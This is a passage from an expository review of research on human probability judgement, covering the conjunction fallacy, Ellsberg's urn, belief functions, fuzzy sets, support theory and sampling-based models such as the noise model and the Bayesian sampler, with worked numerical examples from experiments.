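The last factor, 5 here, measures how much the description supports the claim that a bank teller is a feminist. Whenever it is above 1, the description supports the combination more than it supports "bank teller" alone, on this measure. One part of the combination can also be evidence for the other, as when a man's heart attack makes it more likely that he is over 55.

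Since Linda's description makes feminism both probable and well supported, her case cannot distinguish this account from averaging. In 2013 Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo varied probability and support separately. In one problem, a person has a degree in violin performance, and the basic hypothesis is that the person is an expert mountaineer. The added statement was either "and gives music lessons" or "and owns an umbrella". Almost everyone owns an umbrella, so that addition is highly probable, but a violin degree does not support it. Giving music lessons is less probable but strongly supported. Averaging predicts more fallacies with the umbrella, because a more probable addition produces a higher average. Models that attribute the fallacy to random error predict the same. Instead, the fallacy was more common when the addition was better supported, and Lu reports that the overall results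 contradict both kinds of account.

The experiment is good evidence about which added details make people more likely to commit the fallacy, but it does not establish why people who are asked for a probability, or offered a bet, would report evidential support instead. The confirmation account also does not obviously apply to the "-ing" words, where participants had no evidence to assess and the ease of thinking of examples is the simpler explanation.

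### The disjunction fallacy

"A or B" can never be less probable than A, because it is true whenever A is. Judging it less probable is the disjunction fallacy, which researchers have studied much less than the conjunction fallacy. If people average the probabilities of A and B, they should commit both fallacies. For example, if the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.80, the average is 0.45, which is too high for "A and B" because that cannot exceed 0.10, and too low for "A or B" because that must be at least 0.80.

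In 1993 Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter tested the rule with pairs of categories in which one contained the other, so that participants did not have to interpret the word "or". One problem described a letter home from an English-speaking country with modern technology, unspoilt landscapes and free-roaming wildlife. Participants ranked places the writer might be, including South Africa and Africa. Africa must be at least as probable as South Africa, which it contains. But Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that most participants broke the rule in problems like this one, whether they ranked the places by probability or by willingness to bet on them.

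Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest that people were trying to be informative, because the letter mentions a country and Africa is a continent. That fairly describes how people would answer a friend, but a bet on Africa wins whenever a bet on South Africa does. In one of Bar-Hillel and Neter's studies, betting increased the share of correct answers in eight of ten problems, but only by 2 to 18 percentage points.

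Resemblance does not explain all the errors either. The list also included Holland and Europe, neither of which fits the letter. Bar-Hillel and Neter expected people to prefer the larger category when both fit badly, but 43 per cent ranked Holland as more probable than Europe, and 37 per cent preferred to bet on Holland.

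## Fuzzy sets, belief functions and support theory, 1961 to 1997

Several theories of belief drop Kolmogorov's requirement that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Economists and statisticians dropped it to describe people who do not know the odds. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler dropped it because people's estimates for the parts of an event often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Fuzzy sets instead measure how far a thing belongs to a vague category such as "tall", and psychologists tried using them to explain how people combine concepts. None of these theories explains why people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

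### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each of four bets pays $100 on certain colours:

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

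People choose between the first two bets and then between the last two. The American economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that most people he asked preferred "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

No set of probabilities fits both choices. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so a person who maximises expected utility will bet on the more probable event, whatever $100 is worth to them. The first choice therefore implies

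P(red) > P(black),

and the second implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair. Applying prospect theory's weighting curve to a single set of probabilities does not remove the contradiction, because the curve always gives the more probable event the larger weight.

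In Allais's gambles people know all the chances, but here they know the chance of red and not the chance of black. Most prefer to bet on chances they know. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

Ellsberg put the bets to economists and decision theorists at his seminars, not in a controlled experiment, and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson's choices obeyed Savage's axioms, Jacob Marschak cheerfully broke them, and Savage himself broke them and stood by his choices. Laboratory studies from 1964 onward found the same pattern in many other people. A minority of those Ellsberg asked preferred the unknown chances in both pairs of bets. No single set of probabilities fits those choices either, and Ellsberg thought the people who made them no less reasonable than the majority.

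The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was tempted by the majority's choices but considered them a mistake, and he used a coin toss to argue against them. He compared two plans. In the first, a person bets on "red" if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. In the second, the person bets on "black" for heads and "red or yellow" for tails. Someone with the majority's preferences likes the first plan's bet better whichever way the coin lands, and so should prefer the first plan. But both plans offer a 50 per cent chance of $100, because each wins on exactly one side of the coin, whatever colour the ball is.

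Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem. He had a point, because tossing it cancels out the effect of the unknown proportion of black balls. Raiffa's argument also relies on the sure-thing principle to get from a preference for each bet to a preference for the whole plan. Someone who rejects the principle for the urn can reject it for the coin too.

### Judging a bet by its worst case

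One answer to Ellsberg's problem is to give up the single set of probabilities. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for a person who considers many sets of probabilities possible, works out an option's expected utility under each, and values the option by the lowest result. For the urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 minus the probability of black.

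| Bet | Possible chances of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A person who chooses according to the last column picks "red" and "black or yellow", as most people do. The worst case for "red or yellow" is an urn with no yellow balls, and the worst case for "black" is an urn with no black balls. No urn here could lack both colours, so the values in the column do not follow the rules of probability.

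People can be less pessimistic than this and still make the majority's choices. Ellsberg had proposed a weighted average of the worst case and the person's best guess. Suppose the best guess is that the three colours are equally common, and it gets a quarter of the weight. Then "black" is worth 0.08 of the prize against 0.33 for "red", and "red or yellow" is worth 0.42 against 0.67 for "black or yellow". Any weight below 1 on the best guess gives the same preferences.

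The worst-case rule also avoids the Dutch book argument because someone who follows it, like the cautious commuter, does not buy and sell at the same price. This person would pay nothing for a ticket worth one dollar if the ball is black, and would not sell one for less than 67 cents.

But the rule cannot describe people who prefer the unknown chances. In his doctoral thesis of 1962, Ellsberg covered them by adding the best case to his formula, which required another adjustable number. For Allais's gambles, the rule gives the same answer as expected utility, because when people know the chances there is only one set of probabilities to consider. Haven and Sozzo (2018) report in *A Generalized Probability Framework to Model Economic Agents' Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the economist Mark Machina later found further choices that are seriously difficult to explain with the best-known theories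 designed to handle Ellsberg's and Allais's choices.

### Shafer's belief functions

The statistician Glenn Shafer was more interested in evidence than in bets. In 1976, building on work by Arthur Dempster, he proposed that a person distributes a total weight of 1 over *sets* of possibilities, according to what the evidence supports. The weight on a set does not have to be divided among its members. For the urn, the weights are 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, and no evidence favours black over yellow.

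Shafer defined two numbers for each event. Belief is the total weight on sets that lie entirely inside the event. Plausibility is the total weight on sets that overlap it.

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The belief in black is 0 because the only set that contains black also contains yellow. Belief is not additive, since black and yellow each get 0 but "black or yellow" gets 2/3. Someone who bets on the event with the higher belief makes the majority's choices in Ellsberg's problem. The beliefs equal the worst cases because the belief in an event counts only the weight that cannot go elsewhere.

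Belief functions also avoid Cox's disputed assumption that a single number can represent a degree of belief. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and found it fair assigns a weight of 0.5 each to {heads} and {tails}, whereas someone who knows nothing about the coin assigns the whole weight to {heads, tails}. In the second case, heads has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

Neither theory allows the conjunction fallacy. Any set that lies inside "bank teller and feminist" also lies inside "bank teller", so belief in the combination cannot be higher than belief in "bank teller". With sets of probabilities, every probability in the set obeys the conjunction rule, so the lowest values do too. Ignorance of the odds may explain why someone refuses to bet on Linda's job, but not why someone would rather bet on the combination.

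### Fuzzy sets and the guppy

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets in 1965, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. A man might be tall to degree 0.6. This is not a 60 per cent chance that he is tall, because someone who has measured him exactly may still consider him a borderline case. Zadeh's rules for combining degrees of membership are simple:

- "not A" has 1 minus the degree of A
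- "A and B" has the smaller of the two degrees
- "A or B" has the larger of the two degrees

Psychologists had a use for such degrees because people treat everyday categories as graded. For example, people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a stork (Pisano and Sozzo, 2020, *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*).

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected to the minimum rule with the example of a guppy, a small aquarium fish. People consider a guppy a very typical pet fish, but not a typical pet or a typical fish. If its degree of membership is 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the minimum rule gives 0.5 for "pet fish", when the value should be close to 1.

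A defender of fuzzy sets could reply that typicality is not membership. A penguin is a poor example of a bird but is undoubtedly a bird, and a guppy is entirely a fish. James Hampton's experiments of the late 1980s are harder to answer because he asked about membership. Participants rated items from −3 (definitely not a member) to +3 (definitely a member), and an item's membership weight was the share of participants who rated it positively. Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2014) give the figures for mint and sunglasses in *Quantum Structure in Cognition and the Foundations of Human Reasoning*, and Pisano and Sozzo give those for a razor and curry.

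| Item | First category | Second category | Combination | Zadeh's rule | Hampton's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mint | food: 0.87 | plant: 0.81 | food and plant | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Razor | weapon: 0.63 | tool: 0.78 | weapon and tool | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Curry | spice: 0.90 | herb: 0.40 | spice or herb | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sunglasses | sportswear: 0.40 | sports equipment: 0.20 | sportswear or sports equipment | 0.40 | 0.10 |

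Classical probability cannot produce these results either. It requires the value of "food and plant" for mint to be between 0.68 and 0.81. The upper limit follows from the conjunction rule. The lower limit follows from the overlap: if 87 people in 100 call mint a food and 81 call it a plant, at least 68 must do both. If the same people answer both questions, a result of 0.90 means that at least 9 in 100 accept mint as "food and plant" while denying that it is a plant.

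Although the minimum rule is about degrees, we can test it with the shares of people who say yes if we assume that each person does so whenever the degree exceeds some personal cut-off. Under the rule, anyone who says yes to "food and plant" must then also say yes to "food" and to "plant", so the share for the combination still could not exceed 0.81.

Misreading can explain some of these figures but not all of them. Taken alone, mint's 0.90 would be possible if people understood "food and plant" as "food or plant", as some may do with "friends and colleagues". Curry's 0.75 is too low for "spice or herb", which should be at least 0.90, and too high for "spice and herb", which should be at most 0.40. It is also slightly too high if people took "or" to exclude things that are both. The value could then be at most 0.70, since at least 30 people in 100 must call curry both a spice and a herb.

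Aerts and colleagues think people treat "food and plant" partly as a new concept, and that mint is a better example of this concept than of either "food" or "plant". They model this with quantum probability. People can also accept a contradiction more often than one of its parts. In an example that Aerts and colleagues discuss, 1 per cent of people say that John is tall, 95 per cent that he is not tall, and 15 per cent that he is "tall and not tall". Fuzzy logic, unlike classical logic, allows a contradiction to be partly true, but the minimum rule would give this one only 1 per cent.

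Fuzzy sets also fail to match people's judgments about Linda. Busemeyer and colleagues report the average probabilities that Morier and Borgida's participants gave in 1984: 0.83 for feminist, 0.26 for bank teller, 0.36 for both and 0.60 for either. Zadeh's rules give 0.26 for both and 0.83 for either. Other versions of fuzzy logic replace the minimum with another rule, such as multiplication, but the standard ones never give "and" a value above the minimum, so they cannot give 0.36 either.

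### Support theory

All the theories so far give one value to an event however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler abandoned this in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions, which Tversky and Koehler called hypotheses, and two descriptions of one event can have different probabilities. A person first assesses how much support the evidence gives to each description. The judged probability of hypothesis H, as opposed to its alternative A, is then H's share of the support:

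P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Swapping H and A gives the remaining share, so the two judgements always sum to 1, as binary complementarity requires. What changes is the effect of detail. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths, but the second description unpacks the first into cases. Tversky and Koehler assumed that unpacking tends to increase support. In the more general version that Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997, if H₁ and H₂ are exclusive cases that together make up H, then

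s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

If "homicide" has a support of 2 and "accident" a support of 6, homicide gets a probability of 2/8, or 25 per cent. If mentioning acquaintances and strangers as possible killers raises the support for homicide to 3, its probability rises to 3/9, or 33 per cent. Rottenstreich and Tversky found that people gave a higher probability to homicide when the description was unpacked in this way.

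Unpacking might have this effect by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten, or by drawing attention to possibilities they had in mind but did not take seriously. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, looked for both. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. On average, doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 per cent, while those with the longer list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 per cent. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the longer one.

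Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for their second result. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and each physician estimated the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
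| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The four outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover everything that could happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. Support theory can produce a higher total. Suppose each outcome has a support of 1 when a question names it, but the other three together have a support of only 1.5, instead of 3, when the question doesn't name them. Each named outcome then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent, and the four add up to 160 per cent.

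Physicians might instead have overestimated whatever outcome they were asked about, perhaps because the question hinted that it was likely. In that case, estimates should also add up to more than 100 per cent when there are only two possible outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half estimated the chance that he would die. The averages were 78 and 21 per cent, a total of 99. This supports the theory, although the comparison would be better if physicians had answered both kinds of question.

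Unpacking also affected a decision. The researchers described a woman with a fever and a headache to another 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan, and when it also listed several more serious conditions, 32 per cent did.

Tversky and Koehler pointed out that judged probabilities that total 100 per cent for two-way splits but more for finer ones contradict non-additive theories as well as classical probability. Shafer's beliefs in exclusive events can never add up to more than 1. Plausibilities can, but if the plausibilities of A and not-A added up to 1 for every event, plausibility would equal belief, and both would be ordinary additive probabilities. Neither belief nor plausibility depends on how someone describes an event.

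Busemeyer and colleagues describe a related finding that fits support theory well: people give a higher probability to "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" than to "the hottest day next week will be Sunday". The first wording sets Sunday against a single alternative, while the second suggests a choice among seven days, which increases the support for the other six.

### Unpacking into unlikely cases

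Later experiments found that unpacking can also lower a judged probability, which support theory rules out. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, described people to 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One description was of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah "hates some types of pets". Others judged the same for "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". In each question the alternative was that she loves all pets, so all three described the same event.

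Across all the descriptions, the average judgement was 56.2 without unpacking and 57.3 with a likely case such as tarantulas, but only 44.6 with an unlikely case such as horses. Two other groups studied a list of words that included the likely or the unlikely case before they answered the plain question. Their averages were 55.1 and 55.0, so having an unlikely case in mind did not lower the judgement unless the question mentioned it.

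Hadjichristidis and colleagues concluded that people already think of likely cases when they hear a general description, so naming one adds nothing, while naming an unlikely case makes them consider a poor example as well. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had found that students judged "death from a natural cause" more probable than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". They also noted that Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted that unpacking would raise the judged probability in three problems but found an increase in only two.

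One possible repair is to average the support for the cases instead of adding it. Rottenstreich and colleagues found in 1999 that people thought Linda more likely to be a journalist than to be "a journalist or a realtor" (an estate agent). If "journalist" has a support of 8, "realtor" 2 and the alternative 8, the probability of "journalist" is 8/16, or 50 per cent. For "journalist or realtor", adding the supports gives 10/18, or 56 per cent, while averaging them gives 5/13, or 38 per cent.

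However, averaging does not explain the total of 164 per cent for the heart-attack patient, which support theory explains by adding up support. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people average when they judge by similarity and add when they judge by frequency. As evidence for this, people did not prefer "journalist" to "journalist or realtor" when the question was about a randomly chosen American. A theory that uses both rules must still predict which one people will apply to a new question.

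Even when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people assign to them do not always add up to 100 per cent. *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment* reports totals both above and below 100, and revises support theory's formula to allow for people treating the hypothesis in question differently from its alternative. The revision drops binary complementarity, the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent, which had set support theory apart from its rivals.

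Support theory permits the conjunction fallacy. Suppose "bank teller" has a support of 1, "feminist bank teller" 3, and "bank teller who is not a feminist" 0.5. Unpacking "bank teller" into the two cases may raise its support to anything up to 3.5, so these numbers satisfy the theory's inequalities, and "feminist bank teller" is judged more probable than "bank teller" when each is compared with an equally supported alternative. But supports of 1, 0.4 and 0.7 also satisfy the inequalities, and they produce no fallacy. The theory has a rule for "or" but none for "and", so predicting the fallacy requires a further assumption about where the support for a combination comes from, such as Linda's resemblance to a feminist.

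## Probability theory with samples and noise, 1990 to the present

Support theory lets a judged probability depend on how someone describes the event. Other researchers keep classical probability as a theory of what people believe and attribute the errors to how people turn beliefs into numbers. In their sampling models, a person asked for a probability recalls or imagines a few cases and counts them. Either mistakes in counting or a sensible correction for the small sample can produce answers that break the rules of probability. Two of these models predict the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem, along with some less obvious results, but neither explains every conjunction fallacy.

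### Marr's levels and Anderson's rational analysis

Probability theory regained its place in psychology partly through a distinction that the British neuroscientist David Marr drew in *Vision* (1982) between the levels of computation, algorithm and implementation. The level of computation covers what a system computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices because the total should not depend on the order of the items. The algorithm is the procedure, such as adding digits from right to left and carrying, and the implementation is the parts that perform it. Probability theory may correctly describe what a mind computes even if nobody multiplies probabilities in their head.

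In 1990 the American psychologist John Anderson turned this idea into a method called rational analysis. A researcher specifies what a mental ability is for, what the environment is like and how much effort thinking takes, works out the best possible behaviour, and compares it with what people do. Anderson and Lael Schooler applied the method to forgetting in 1991. They recorded when words appeared in newspaper headlines and in speech to children, and when different people sent Anderson email. The longer a word or sender had been absent, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and this likelihood fell along the same kind of curve as human memory. People may therefore forget things roughly in line with how unlikely they are to need them. Oaksford and Chater's explanation of Wason's four cards is also a rational analysis, and its assumption about the environment is that Ds and 3s are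 rare.

### Bayesian models and their critics

Bayesian models, in which people hold degrees of belief and update them by Bayes' rule, did especially well in perception. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch together. The most accurate estimate weights each sense by its precision. If errors from touch have four times the variance of errors from sight, sight should get 4/5 of the weight. When Ernst and Banks made the image noisier, people relied more on touch, by about the amount this weighting predicts.

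In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum found a similar match in word learning. People who saw one Dalmatian labelled with an invented word often applied the word to other dogs, but after seeing three Dalmatians they mostly limited it to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog" and one dog in ten were a Dalmatian, three randomly chosen dogs would all be Dalmatians only one time in a thousand.

In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected that many Bayesian modelers ignore mental processes and seldom measure the environment to which the mind is supposed to be adapted. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that the models can fit almost any result. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) quotes their complaint that there are "too many arbitrary ways that priors, likelihoods etc. can be altered" after the fact.

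In the size–weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. People expect larger things to be heavier, and Bayesian inference, which combines that expectation with the sensation of weight, should therefore make the larger object feel heavier. Researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian" until 2016, when Megan Peters and colleagues modeled it as Bayesian inference using expectations about density instead.

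Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012 that Bayesian probability is a framework for building models, and that each model makes predictions that can fail. This is a good defence of models whose priors come from independent measurements, as Anderson and Schooler's did, but a weak one when researchers choose the prior to fit the answers.

In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as how long a man of a given age would live. The typical answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives when the prior is measured from real statistics. Michael Mozer and colleagues showed in 2008 that the group's answers would look much the same if each person knew of only two cases. So even with a measured prior, the answers may not be enough to identify the mental process that produced them.

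### Why a mind might count samples

Exact Bayesian calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of unknown facts grows. To find the probability of one hypothesis, Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the evidence, which is a sum over every possible combination of those facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

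Sampling avoids the sum. Someone who can draw cases in proportion to their probability only has to count how many of them have the feature in question. For N independent cases, the typical error of the resulting proportion is

√(P(1 − P)/N),

which doesn't depend on the number of possibilities. With 100 cases and a true probability of 0.5, the typical error is 0.05. Drawing the cases can be difficult too, but statisticians have methods that move from one possibility to a similar one and decide whether to stay by comparing the two probabilities. The impossible sum divides both probabilities, so it cancels out of the comparison.

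People probably draw far fewer than 100 cases. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) uses the example of a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players try to knock a coconut off a stick. Players can estimate their chances by remembering past throws or imagining new ones. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 throws to be almost certain that an estimate is within 0.02 of the true probability. A player who imagines only one throw, a successful one, and reports the proportion of successes will claim to be certain of winning.

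### The noise model

Fintan Costello, a computer scientist, and Paul Watts, a physicist, assume that memory holds a large number of episodes, each marked as containing event A or not. A person counts the episodes marked A but misreads each mark with probability d. The share read as A consists of the correctly read As and the misread others, so the average judgement is

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

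Random misreading therefore causes a systematic bias. When A is rare, many more episodes without A are misread as A than the reverse. With d at 0.1, a true value of 0.05 becomes 0.14, and 0.95 becomes 0.86. Judgements move towards 0.5, which is one form of the conservatism that Edwards described.

The formula also explains why estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than the estimate for the whole. If the event has n mutually exclusive parts, the excess is (n − 1)d. Judgements of A and not-A still sum to 1 on average, because the two biases cancel.

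But a single error rate cannot explain the physicians' judgements about the heart-attack patient, whose four possible outcomes they gave a total of 164 per cent. The model predicts a total of 1 + 2d for four outcomes that cover every possibility, so the error rate d would have to be 0.32. No average judgement could then be below 32 per cent, yet the physicians gave the least likely outcome 14 per cent.

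In the original version of the model, the conjunction fallacy results from random variation in people's judgements. The average judgement of "A and B" cannot exceed that of A, but a person may still sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A. This can happen at most half the time. Costello and Watts consider this limit realistic, because experiments that guard against misreading usually find rates of 50 per cent or less. In their own data, 83 people judged the probability of different kinds of weather on a random day in Ireland, and 49 per cent of the judgements of combinations such as "cloudy and cold" were fallacies.

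To explain higher rates, they later added extra error for combined events, on the grounds that there is more to misread. Suppose that Linda's true probability of being a bank teller is 0.10 and of being a feminist bank teller 0.08, and that the error rates are 0.1 and 0.2. The average judgements are

bank teller: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.18

feminist bank teller: 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.2 ≈ 0.25.

The average answers break the conjunction rule even though the underlying beliefs obey it. If both parts are improbable, the extra error can also produce a double fallacy, in which the conjunction is rated more probable than either part. Averaging the parts cannot produce this result.

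### Judgements that should cancel

The best evidence for the noise model comes from adding and subtracting several judgements by the same person. Classical probability requires each combination in the table below to equal zero. The noise model predicts zero when a combination adds as many judgements as it subtracts, because the errors cancel. Otherwise, d or 2d is left over. In Costello and Watts's second experiment, 66 students judged nine pairs of weather events. The last two columns are in percentage points.

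| Combination of judgements | Noise model | Average result | If people averaged the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.9 | 0 |
| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) − A | d | 26.5 | 50 |
| A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | d | 25.4 | 50 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) + (B and not A) − (A or B) | 2d | 48.7 | 100 |

People's judgements deviated from the law of total probability, shown in the third row, by about 26 points. The deviations in the first two rows were close to zero, even though 46 per cent of the judgements of "A and B" were fallacies. Costello and Watts pooled those two rows to get an average of −0.01, but this makes the model's fit look better than it was, because two deviations of nearly 4 points in opposite directions cancel out. Extra error for combined events can explain small deviations like these.

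A heuristic can make the errors cancel without containing the rules of probability, although Costello and Watts argue otherwise. Suppose people judge both "A and B" and "A or B" by averaging the probabilities of the parts. The two averages then add up to A + B, so the first row is zero. The last column of the table shows that plain averaging also gives zero for the second row and the same one-to-two ratio for the others. In 2016 Håkan Nilsson and colleagues likewise argued that heuristics can produce surprisingly rational estimates.

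Plain averaging predicts a leftover bias twice as large as the one people showed. It also predicts a fallacy for almost every conjunction, whereas fallacies are rare for some pairs. Nilsson's version reduces the excess bias by giving more weight to the less probable part.

Costello and Watts also estimated d for each student and found that students with higher values committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57. This is weaker support than it seems, because their measure of d increases with the judgement of "A and B", so anyone who overestimates conjunctions will have a higher d and also commit more fallacies.

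### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater explain the same bias without any misreading. In their model, people count correctly but know that a few cases are a poor guide, so they combine the count with a prior expectation about probabilities in general. The prior has the same effect as adding β imaginary cases of A and β of not-A. Someone who finds A in S out of N cases answers

(S + β)/(N + 2β).

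When β is 1, all probabilities are equally likely in advance, and a player who imagines one successful throw at the coconut estimates a chance of 2/3 instead of 1. The average judgement is

N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β),

which is the formula of the noise model with d = β/(N + 2β). For Linda, let β be 1, and suppose that people draw eight cases for "bank teller" but only three for "feminist bank teller", because each case takes longer to check against two descriptions. The averages are

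bank teller: 8/10 × 0.10 + 1/10 = 0.18

feminist bank teller: 3/5 × 0.08 + 1/5 ≈ 0.25.

These are exactly the noise model's numbers, so average answers to such questions cannot separate the two models.

Zhu and colleagues call the bias rational because it makes estimates more accurate. Suppose all probabilities are equally likely and a person has seen one case. Reporting the raw proportion, which must be 0 or 1, gives an average squared error of 1/6. Reporting 1/3 instead of 0, or 2/3 instead of 1, reduces the error to 1/18.

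The resulting estimates are not coherent. After one throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off, β = 1 gives 2/3 for "hit", 2/3 for "hit and knocked off" and 1/3 for "hit but not knocked off". The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues reply that people who draw new cases for every question will seldom be coherent anyway, so they lose little by giving up coherence on average.

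Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this defence, which is that a person cannot consistently consider all probabilities equally likely for "A and B", for "A and not B" and for A itself. The correction is better than none, but a prior that treated the events consistently would be better still, because it would give coherent answers on average and produce no average fallacy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use one prior for everything because it is often unclear whether a question is about a simple event or a combination.

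### Icy and frosty days

The two models do differ over conditional probability. In the noise model, a person judges the chance that an icy day is also frosty by finding the remembered days they read as icy, then working out what share of those they also read as frosty. Misreading affects both steps. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only icy days and estimates the chance of frost as they would any other probability.

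Suppose that 10 per cent of days are icy, 10 per cent are frosty and 8 per cent are both, so the true conditional probability is 0.80. With d at 0.1, the Bayesian sampler predicts an average answer of 0.74. The noise model predicts

0.077/0.18 ≈ 0.43,

because half of the days read as icy were not icy.

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students to judge the probability of "icy" and "frosty" weather in England, and of "normal" and "typical" weather, with each student answering every question three times. They used the answers to calculate four expressions that involve conditional probabilities and equal zero under the law of total probability. The noise model predicts zero for all four. The Bayesian sampler predicts positive values for improbable events that tend to occur together and negative values for probable events that do. All four values were positive for icy and frosty, while for normal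 and typical three were negative and one was close to zero. The Bayesian sampler gave the best fit to the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, and the noise model to those of 18.

The words in each pair are nearly synonyms, so "icy or frosty" may sound like one description followed by a rewording. However, leaving out the questions with "or" did not change the outcome. In the other experiment, 84 students judged less closely related pairs, such as cold and rainy. Zhu and colleagues found values close to zero for these pairs, as both models predict. The Bayesian sampler still gave the better fit for more students, 52 against 32.

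These experiments favour the Bayesian sampler's treatment of conditional questions, but they do not show that people use a prior. Zhu and colleagues point out that a noise model in which people imagine only icy days would predict the same averages.

### The spread of single answers

Individual answers contain more information than averages. The Bayesian sampler corrects its estimate after counting the sampled cases, so no answer can be below d or above 1 − d. With eight cases and β = 1, the lowest possible answer is 10 per cent. In *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, Powell (2023) reanalysed Zhu and colleagues' data and found that 41 per cent of answers in one experiment and 60 per cent in the other were outside the range implied by the best estimate of each person's d. Powell concluded that people misread their samples, as Costello and Watts propose, but treat conditional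 questions as the Bayesian sampler does.

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, reached a different conclusion by looking at how much people's repeated answers vary. Imagine an event that someone believes never happens. Under the noise model, misreadings raise the average answer and also make the answers vary. Under the Bayesian sampler, every answer is exactly d. If m is a person's average answer to a question, the variance should be

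noise model: m(1 − m)/N

Bayesian sampler: [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N.

In the two earlier experiments and two new ones, the variance was lower than the noise model allows, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The estimates implied that people drew only about three to seven cases per question. The pattern was clear for groups but not for most individuals. Rounding may also have lowered the variance, since someone who rounds every answer about a rare event to 5 per cent will show no variation.

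A prior probably explains only part of the bias. Sundh and colleagues estimated d at 0.04 to 0.08, but Powell fitted average answers and estimated it at above one third for 37 of 83 participants in the experiment with less closely related pairs. If β is no higher than 1, the Bayesian sampler cannot produce a d above one third, even if people draw only one case. Sundh and colleagues accept that people may both misread cases and correct for having few of them.

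### Probable combinations and repeated sampling

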